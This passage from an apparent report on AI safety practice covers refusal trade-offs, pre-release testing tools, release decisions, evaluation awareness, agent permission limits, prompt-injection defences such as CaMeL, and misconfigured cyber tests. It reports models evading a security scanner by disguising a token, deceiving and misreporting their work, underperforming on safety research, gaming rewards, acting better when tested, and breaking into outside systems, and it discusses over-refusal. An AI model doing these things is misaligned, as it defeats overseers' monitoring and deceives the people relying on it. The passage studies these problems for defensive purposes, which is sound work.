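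It is less clear whether safety-directed pretraining makes models refuse more harmless requests. Maini and colleagues mention a modest increase in unnecessary refusals in their introduction, but found no increase in a test of 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Sam and colleagues found that models refused fewer harmless requests when the safety material entered pretraining earlier. Safer training doesn't always lead to more unnecessary refusals, but developers have to measure both safety and refusals.

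Even a small increase in refusals affects many people. Suppose the training that cuts the invented service's seriously harmful answers from 10 a day to 1 also makes it refuse one more harmless request in every 1,000. The service would then refuse 10,000 more harmless requests a day to prevent 9 harmful answers, or about 1,100 refusals for each answer prevented. The service's monitor raised about as many false alarms, but reviewers could release the answers it wrongly flagged, whereas a refusal leaves them no answer to release. Some refusals also do harm, for instance when somebody asks what to do about an overdose.

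The new refusals are much easier to measure than the harm they prevent. Reviewers who read 20,000 random conversations a day would see about 20 of these refusals daily, but they would find one of the remaining harmful answers only about once every 500 days. A company that relied on these samples alone would learn almost nothing about how much harm the training prevented.

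## Testing a model before release

Before release, a developer can put a model into situations that are likely to make it fail, while nobody depends on its answers. If the developer instead waits for rare failures to turn up in ordinary use, that may take a long time, and the failures can hurt users in the meantime.

### From a named harm to a decision

Suppose the invented service wants to replace its model but worries that the new one will give dangerous advice on combining medicines. Its pharmacists write 1,000 requests likely to produce such advice, run the new model on them, and grade the answers. If no more than 10 answers are dangerous, a limit managers set in advance, the company releases the model. Otherwise it can restrict the model, for instance by leaving questions about medicines to the old one, or withhold and retrain it.

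The limit applies only to these difficult requests, so it doesn't predict how often users would get dangerous advice. A model near the limit can also pass by luck. If its true rate on such requests is 1.5 percent, it still has about a 12 percent chance of giving 10 or fewer dangerous answers. If the company retrains it without improving it and tests five versions on fresh requests, the chance that at least one version passes is

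1 − 0.88^5 = 0.47

A company that keeps retesting therefore needs a stricter limit, or a final test that it uses only once.

OpenAI also sets thresholds for what a model can do, however well it behaves. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement capabilities. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well.

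Reaching a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 although it had rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, a decision covered in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Someone has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

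### Letting models write and grade the tests

Researchers spend a lot of time building realistic tests by hand. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduces an open-source tool that only requires a person to write a short description of each scenario. In one scenario, an auditor model poses as a hospital administrator and asks the model under test to review a patient's case. The files include a memo saying that managers will shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments, and a settings file that could be used to switch off the monitoring.

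The auditor plays the user, invents the results of any tools, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scores the conversation on 36 scales, such as deception of the user, and people read the most worrying cases.

Anthropic tested 14 models this way, using 111 descriptions. Five models served as auditors, and each ran every description on all 14 models, which produced 70 conversations per description and 7,770 in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best on most scales, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often real users would see the behaviour.

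The judges were also biased. GPT-5 scored OpenAI's models more leniently than the other judges did, which is consistent with Goel and colleagues' finding that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

Petri is meant for exploring, while its companion tool, described in *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. The tool turns a written description of the behaviour into scenarios, conducts the conversations and scores each from 1 to 10. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models, with 300 conversations for each combination of behaviour and model. Planning and generating all 19,200 conversations took only a few days.

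Bloom was tested on models instructed to adopt ten odd habits and on the same models without the instructions. It could tell the two apart for nine of the habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as much. The best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores, but this was measured on only 40 conversations.

The results depended heavily on the auditor. In tests for a habit of becoming steadily more enthusiastic, the gap between the altered and ordinary models was about 1 point with GPT-5 as the auditor and about 6 with the others. A low score can therefore mean that the model behaves well or that the auditor is bad at eliciting misbehavior. A developer can find out which by running the same test on a model it has deliberately made to misbehave, just as planted errors reveal whether reviewers are paying attention.

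Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests harder for models to recognise. Version 3.0 followed in May. That month, Anthropic also combined Petri with Bloom and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI company. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026). But when Anthropic released the tool, it found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, so the tests still depended on which problems people thought to test for.

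### Replaying real conversations

A *production evaluation* takes its situations from real use, so testers don't have to invent them. Williams and colleagues tested one version at OpenAI by having a new model write the next reply in users' conversations with an older one. They used automated graders to find new kinds of misbehaviour and to forecast how often known kinds would occur after release. Once the model was released, they checked the forecasts by running the same graders on real conversations.

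The method correctly predicted whether a problem behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of the 13.

Replaying conversations was less good at predicting exact rates. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that the new model would behave like the last one, mainly because many rates had barely changed. Of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it forecast 8 more accurately than that assumption did. A developer mainly needs a warning when a behaviour is about to change, so the method is more useful than its overall result suggests.

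Williams and colleagues found that a replay would have revealed calculator hacking, OpenAI's name for a new way GPT-5.1 gamed its training reward, before the model's release. But calculator hacking also produced their worst forecast for GPT-5.4. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. At the invented service, the forecast would be 170 cases a day and the actual number would be 3,520.

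Agents are harder to test this way because the files and websites they used may have since changed. Williams and colleagues had some success with simulated tools, but their main results exclude OpenAI's coding agent and business customers.

Agents can also fail in ways that short tests don't reveal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which misbehaved in new ways once staff began using it. In one case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran.

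OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and replayed past sessions with stronger safeguards. The stronger safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But they missed a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. Grading failures only by the damage they cause would underrate one like this.

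### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them.

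The model had improved in another way: it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Mint describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. The new version might have scored better on a test that measured only completed tasks.

OpenAI hopes to train new models from the same base, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If that works, the company loses some time and the last stage of training but keeps the pretraining. On 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model OpenAI was holding back.

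This is good evidence that testing can stop a release, which the experts' unease about GPT-4o did not do. But neither Rai nor Mint gives the test scores or a threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

Comparing a model with its predecessor also can't reveal faults they share. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, was doing poor work on safety research. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports a follow-up test in which the model met about 10 percent of the requirements when OpenAI presented a coding task as safety research, and 16 percent when it presented a matching task as capabilities work. OpenAI has no evidence that the model underperformed strategically. But if GPT-6.1 Astra had done equally badly, comparing it with GPT-6 Astra would not have revealed the problem.

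### Written safety arguments before training

A capable model can do damage during training, before any release test. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document a model's safety before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. The documents would ideally amount to a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer would then have to give positive reasons to continue, and couldn't rely only on the model not having failed a test.

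In August, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold for a similar reason. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company wanted more evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller runs before going ahead.

The proposed argument covers how the developer trains, contains and monitors the model. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the review that follows. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

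Requiring a dissent makes it someone's job to find the weak points, which is useful when everyone else wants to continue. But only senior staff at the company have vetoes. thezvi would extend vetoes to the board and technical staff. He doubts that the listed safeguards amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when something prevents it, which would include the command that timed out.

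The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and from there to customers.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed thresholds for the whole industry, so that a cautious developer would not fall behind its rivals. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. To compare models' abilities, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones.

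Perplexity is a weak basis for a shared limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify how to enforce the limits.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of ordinary tasks but never in tests it detects. If it detects 80 percent of tests, the measured rate will be 1 percent. If a later version detects 95 percent, the measured rate will fall to 0.25 percent, although the model behaves no better in real use.

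Models' awareness of being tested has already affected real tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, cites earlier work in which this awareness changed the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3. According to Ivanov, who quotes Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo later said it couldn't properly assess that model's alignment, partly because the model was strongly aware of being tested.

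Artificial tests contain many clues that they are tests. When Anthropic compared Petri's simulated users with real ones, the simulated users wrote the word "curious" 233 times as often. Some messages also had dates from before the end of the model's training data, so they could not have come from a live conversation.

Real conversations lack most of these clues. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. OpenAI's training guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and stopping work if the rate exceeds a set level.

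Developers can also make a test more convincing by giving the model real tools, but the model may do real harm if it escapes the test environment. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from an environment meant to contain them. Sözcü's *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi*, citing emails seen by the New York Times, reports that two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor supervision of tests. The executives told staff to run the tests as fast as possible so that models could come out on time.

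### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators don't have a release date to meet, and they may test for things the developer overlooked. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks through other organisations' software. OpenAI said in September that decisions about AI development need evidence that outside experts can examine, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI details six cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior*.

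How much testers can find depends on their access. Testers who have only a public chatbot can send it messages and read the answers. Williams and colleagues showed that they can also replay conversations from a public collection, which gave weaker but still informative forecasts. To find out whether training rewarded deception, testers need to see the training data and earlier versions of the model.

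In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four organisations some of this access: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the organisations can see versions of models from partway through training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI would notice.

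This is less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for the conclusions, but it can't remove anything merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information it learns only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can report that OpenAI declined to do so.

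## Limiting what a system can do

Even a well-trained and well-tested model will sometimes produce a harmful output. The damage depends partly on what the surrounding system allows the model to do. A language model only produces text, and separate software, called the *harness*, turns that text into actions (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*). If the harness has no access to a company's bank account, the model can't spend the company's money, whatever it writes.

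### Ways to limit damage

Suppose the invented service adds an agent that handles refunds. Under the principle of *least privilege*, the company gives the agent only the permissions this task requires. The agent can read orders and issue refunds, but it can't change prices or delete accounts. In *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026) consider permissions a promising way to keep AI under control in defence and intelligence work, and propose using benchmarks for specific tasks to decide which permissions to look at first.

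*Isolation* cuts the agent off from outside networks and other systems, so its mistakes affect only what is inside. But it takes a lot of upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that someone has to configure each new capability, and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation.

Spending and rate limits cap the damage when an agent misuses a permission it needs. If the refund agent can pay out at most $2,000 a day, the most it can lose is

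daily limit × detection delay in days

A fault that goes unnoticed for 17 days can cost up to $34,000. Halving either the refund limit or the time taken to notice the fault halves the maximum loss. But a limit set too low delays genuine refunds on busy days.

In a trial run, the system lists what an action would do without doing it. A manager who expects to close 40 old accounts can see that the command would close 4,000. Backups allow a company to restore data afterwards, but only if it keeps them for longer than it takes to discover a fault. If it deletes backups after 30 days and discovers a fault 40 days after it occurred, every remaining copy may contain the fault. The system also shouldn't have permission to delete the backups. Backups can't make a leaked document secret again.

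### Which actions need a person

A company can decide how closely to check an action by asking whether anyone can undo it and how far its effects reach. Anthropic used both criteria to grade harm in real Claude Code sessions. On its scale from 0 to 10, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

The first three rows of this table follow Claude Code's auto mode. The fourth reflects Anthropic's advice that people should review high-stakes changes themselves.

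| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Reach | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read or search files | Nothing to undo | The project | None |
| Edit a file in a project that keeps old versions | Yes | The project | None |
| Run a command or use an outside service | Sometimes | Possibly other systems | Automated |
| Change a system that customers depend on | Often not fully | Customers | A person |
| Send secrets outside the company | No | Anyone | Always refused |

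Sorting actions this way leaves people with fewer decisions and more time for each. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a day. Spending 2 minutes checking each one would require 500 reviewers. If only 100 actions need human review, three reviewers can spend 10 minutes on each.

The weakness is that an action's risk can depend on what else the agent can do. Reading a confidential file does no harm by itself, but it is dangerous if the agent can also post to a public website. Risk can also depend on the destination, since a code upload that may be routine for a private store is a leak if the store is public. If the company puts an action in the wrong row, the agent may take it without anyone reviewing it.

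### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code users had removed many of the manual checks before auto mode became the default. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule letting Claude Code run certain shell commands without asking. It says 5 percent allowed any command and another 43 percent allowed programs such as Python to run freely, which is nearly equivalent because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. Auto mode suspends these broad rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a tool that tidies up code.

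The automated check has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover:

- destroying data or sending it outside
- weakening security, for example by switching off logs
- using untrusted code, or login details that the agent happened to find
- skipping reviews or changing things that other people share

The user's request can authorise some of these actions, but the check should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

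The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. In a test on 10,000 real actions by agents that Anthropic's staff were using, a fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 percent. A slower second stage, which re-examines only the flagged actions, reduced this to 0.4 percent. But the two stages together missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

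When the check blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and can try a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it stops. At a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, twenty mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions. Three mistaken blocks in a row would be very rare if they were independent, but Claude may retry with a similar action that the check blocks for the same reason.

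On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

An agent that reads web pages or emails may come across a *prompt injection*, an instruction planted there to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. Auto mode tries to detect these. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If repeats of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, then by the rule of three the test can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 4 percent of scenarios. The test also shows little about what auto mode adds, because only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

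CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), doesn't rely on detecting bad text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a team chat and tell him that a meeting is at 3pm:

1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request, but not the chat, and writes a short program: read the chat, extract Bob's address, send the message.
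2. A *quarantined* model, which can't use any tools, reads the chat and returns the address.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and checks those labels against security rules before every action.

If someone writes in the chat that the agent should forward the company's files, the agent won't do so, however persuasive the text is, because the program has no step for forwarding files and the quarantined model can't add one.

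The quarantined model could still return the wrong address. A rule against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would stop the message from going there, but it would also block the user's genuine request unless the company trusted the chat. CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add actions to the plan, but protecting the data depends on rules that somebody has to write.

Researchers disagree about how much this reduces the useful work a system can do. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for agents, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) calls it significant and introduces a rival system, GAAP, that can plan in several rounds. GAAP completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as an unprotected agent, although its structure still caused failures in about 4 percent of tasks. The same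 paper cites a score of zero for CaMeL on a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. CaMeL probably scored zero because those tasks require plans that go beyond the user's first request.

The drawbacks of such limits are clearer for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for whatever might appear, such as a cookie banner. Its plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with 4 on AgentDojo, and the system kept at most 57 percent of leading models' performance. Misleading content on the screen could also steer the agent into the wrong branch of its plan.

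Restrictions may reduce a system's usefulness more on longer tasks, because if the system treats everything derived from sensitive data as sensitive, the restrictions spread to later steps. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulated tasks with 4 to 20 connected tool calls and found that the avoidable loss of usefulness grew with the number of calls. The loss also depended on how the agents were connected, so better designs may reduce it.

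CaMeL checks its rules only when the program reaches each action, which may be after hours of work. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole program before it starts. This check can enforce a rule such as "isolating a computer requires approval" along every path the program could take. If a program breaks a rule, the check returns the path that breaks it, and the privileged model can write a new program. The check also covers some paths that could never occur, so it may reject safe programs.

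### Misconfigured tests at four AI companies

In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs for cases where a model might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment, which involved an outside testing company called Irregular, was connected to the internet. Anthropic says neither company knew.

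The earliest incident was in April, so detection took about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything. Random sampling would probably have missed the problem too, because a sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4 percent chance of including one of the six. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records and raised its count to four affected evaluations.

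Other companies had the same problem. Meta disclosed an incident on 5 August and blamed it on a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Irregular attributed this to the same security issues. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, adds OpenAI, for incidents separate from the Hugging Face attack, and argues that the episode is better understood as a problem of managing a supplier than as four companies losing control of their models.

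The models' own judgement was an unreliable substitute for isolation. One of Anthropic's models recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on, another reached the correct conclusion but then abandoned it, and a third stopped. Google's model also stopped once it recognised that the companies were real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, so safety depended heavily on a network restriction, which was missing. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

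Monitoring these tests is difficult because the models are supposed to carry out simulated attacks. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that existing monitors flag most of this legitimate activity. The company says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that it has fixed the known problems. Woodward, a critic, told The Record that outsiders can't verify any of Irregular's account.

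The network restriction would have been much easier to check than the models' behaviour, because a model may misbehave once in thousands of runs, while an open connection is usually open every time someone tries it. Before a test starts, an engineer can try to reach an outside server from inside the environment, and one success shows that the isolation has failed. Companies can check other limits in the same way, by restoring a backup or attempting a payment above the spending limit. They have to repeat these checks because settings change, and Irregular now plans to revalidate its tests before each run.

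Such a check covers only the routes somebody thinks to try. It would not have found the previously unknown vulnerability that OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet before they attacked Hugging Face. An alarm on outgoing traffic might have detected the connection as it happened. The alarm would also produce few false positives in an environment that should have no outside connections, since any connection would indicate a problem.

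## What correction costs against what prevention costs

A company pays for prevention whether or not the failure would have happened. Correction costs little until something goes wrong, but by then the failure has already hurt people. A company can use a simple formula to compare the two for failures it can describe in advance.

### When prevention pays

Suppose a company is considering a measure against one kind of failure. The comparison needs seven quantities:

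| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q | Probability that the failure arises at all |
| λ | Harms per day once it has arisen |
| h | Average cost of one harm |
| D | Days from the first harm until a repair takes effect |
| e | Share of the harms that the measure removes |
| c | Price of the measure |
| b | Value of the harmless outputs that the measure blocks |

D includes both the detection delay and the time the repair takes. Without the measure, the expected loss is q × λ × h × D. The measure removes a share e of this, so it pays when

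q × e × λ × h × D > c + b

Let q = 0.1, e = 0.8, λ = 10 and h = $1,000. Each day of delay then adds 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 × $1,000 = $800 to the benefit of prevention. If the company would take 20 days to find and repair the failure, prevention is worth $16,000. If it would take 60 days, prevention is worth $48,000. A measure that costs $30,000 and blocks nothing useful loses $14,000 in the first case and gains $18,000 in the second. It breaks even at 37.5 days. Real delays have been both shorter and longer than that. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in about five days, but took up to 54 days to record its agent's breach of the Medicare portal.

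The cost of blocking harmless outputs can reverse the answer, because it accumulates for as long as the measure is in place. If the measure refuses 1,000 harmless requests a day and each answer would have been worth 5 cents to the user, b is $18,250 over a year. The total cost is then $48,250, and the measure narrowly fails even at 60 days.

The company could also spend the money on finding failures sooner. Cutting D from 60 days to 20 saves 0.1 × 10 × $1,000 × 40 = $40,000, nearly as much as the preventive measure. Doing both saves $56,000, not $88,000, because each reduces the losses the other could prevent. A company that has already cut its delay to 20 days would lose money by buying the $30,000 measure, which would save only another $16,000.

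The formula assumes that prevention leaves D unchanged, which is often wrong when a company learns of failures from complaints. Suppose 1 percent of harms lead to a complaint and a repair takes 10 days. At 10 harms a day, the first complaint comes after 100 harms on average, or 10 days, and another 100 harms occur during the repair, for a total of 200. A measure that removes 80 percent of harms leaves 2 a day. The first complaint still comes after 100 harms, but that takes 50 days, and 20 more harms occur during the repair. The total falls only to 120, so the measure is worth $8,000 instead of $16,000. A measure with an 80 percent chance of stopping the failure completely would be worth the full $16,000.

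### Where the formula breaks down

If a harm is over before anyone detects it, correction can't help the victim, and D no longer matters. For example, if an agent deletes the only copy of a company's records, fixing the agent an hour later helps only other companies. The benefit of prevention is then q × e × H, where H is the whole loss. With H = $5 million and q = 0.01, a measure that removes 80 percent of the risk is worth $40,000. That is more than the $30,000 it costs, even though the failure is ten times less likely than in the earlier example.

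Averages are also a poor guide to losses that nobody can recover from. A certain loss of $1,000 and a one in a million chance of losing $1 billion have the same average, but most companies would not survive a $1 billion loss.

Nobody can estimate q or e for a failure that nobody has thought of. A spending limit reduces the damage from a misdirected payment whatever caused it, whereas a filter against dangerous drug combinations addresses only that one danger. A company that applies the formula only to named failures will therefore undervalue broad limits and fast detection.

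The calculation is most misleading for harms that nobody reports. D may be years, which makes prevention very valuable, but a company can only count the harms it knows about. If it hears of one harm in 100, it will set λ at 0.1 instead of 10 and calculate the benefit at 60 days as $480 instead of $48,000. Someone whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a job may never find out why, so an employer could receive no complaints and conclude that prevention is worthless. Reading a random sample of decisions would give a better estimate of λ, if the errors are common enough to appear in it.

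### Meta's move from automated removal to user reports

The closest thing to a field comparison of correction and prevention comes from social media, where the choice is similar but concerns people's posts rather than AI outputs. In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal and severe violations. For less severe ones, it would rely more on user reports before acting.

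Meta scaled back its automated removals because it was blocking harmless posts. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of posts a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. It switched off automated systems that made too many errors, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal.

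The table gives Meta's later figures. The last column is *prevalence*, the estimated share of content views that went to violating material.

| Quarter | Wrongful removals | Violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 10 to 20 percent of removals | 0.06 to 0.07 percent |
| Q1 2025 | US mistakes down by half | About 0.09 percent |
| Q3 2025 | Under 10 percent of removals on Facebook, under 13 percent on Instagram | 0.19 to 0.20 percent |
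| Q4 2025 | Similar, apart from a brief bug that more than doubled them | 0.15 to 0.16 percent |
| Q2 2026 | About 9 percent on Facebook, 8 percent on Instagram | 0.20 to 0.21 percent |

The figures behind an apparent tripling in views of violent content are not directly comparable. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the rise that quarter largely to new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. Meta also planned to start using AI in these measurements in 2026.

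Meta attributed the rise in early 2025 partly to its work on reducing enforcement mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the fall at the end of 2025 to adjustments in automated detection, but its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest rise to real-world events. Most other kinds of violating content stayed about as common. Nudity on Facebook became less common in 2026 after Meta used language models to find posts its older systems had missed, which suggests that better detection can reduce harm without a large increase in wrongful removals.

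The fall in mistakes is just as hard to interpret. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* reports a fall of more than 75 percent in the United States, but Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* says Meta had not explained how it calculated its earlier figure of 50 percent. Social Media Today adds that a company that removes less will make fewer mistakes anyway. If Meta removed half as many posts and one in ten removals was still wrong, its mistakes would halve without any improvement in accuracy.

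The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an outside campaign group, found a much larger increase in abuse. It studied nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives in the six months before and after the change. The rates below are calculated from the counts in Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*.

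| Kind of comment | Before | After | Per 10,000 comments before | Per 10,000 comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | Over 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Threats rose fourfold, but the number of comments also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so threats per comment rose about 1.7-fold. The bullying rate did not change. The total number of threats still matters more for the politicians than the rate. The counts are rough because AI models labelled the comments and were right about 79 percent of the time.

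The same researchers used Meta's reports to check whether users had taken over finding violations. Automated removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. Meta estimates that one or two in ten removals were mistakes. At that rate, at least 14 million of the 17.8 million fewer removals would have been correct, unless the systems that Meta switched off were much less accurate than the rest.

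None of this isolates the effect of the switch to user reports. Meta started recommending more political content at about the same time, which probably brought more hostile readers to politicians' pages, and a new US president took office that month. SMEX, a digital rights group, notes that Meta also changed how it assesses violations such as hate speech, so some posts that used to count as violations no longer do. Meta disputes the campaign group's conclusions and says hate speech stayed stable throughout 2025.

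Meta could have found out by keeping the old automated checks for a random half of posts and having reviewers label samples from both halves without knowing which half each post came from. The result would not have settled whether the change was worthwhile, because someone would still have to decide how many wrongly removed posts are as bad as one threat that stays up.

### Learning from gradual release

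OpenAI releases increasingly capable systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer, an approach it calls *iterative deployment*. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected a sudden leap to human-level AI, which is why it initially held back its GPT-2 model. The company now expects continuous progress. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, failures should appear while they are still small, and society has time to adapt. Real use also reveals problems nobody predicted. For example, limited use by OpenAI's staff exposed failures in a long-running model that the company's tests had missed.

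Gradual release limits harm only if the company watches the first users closely. In the example above, a release to 1 percent of users would cause 0.1 harms a day instead of 10. If 1 percent of harms led to a complaint, the first complaint would take 1,000 days on average, so a month without complaints would be almost no evidence of safety. If the first users were staff who noticed and reported half of the harms, the first report would come after about 2 harms, or 20 days. One more harm would occur during the 10-day repair, for a total of 3 instead of 200. But staff may use the system differently from customers and never trigger the failure.

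OpenAI accepts that some risks may become unacceptable, in which case it might test a model in a secure setting or restrict it to trusted users instead of releasing it widely. It also writes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise.

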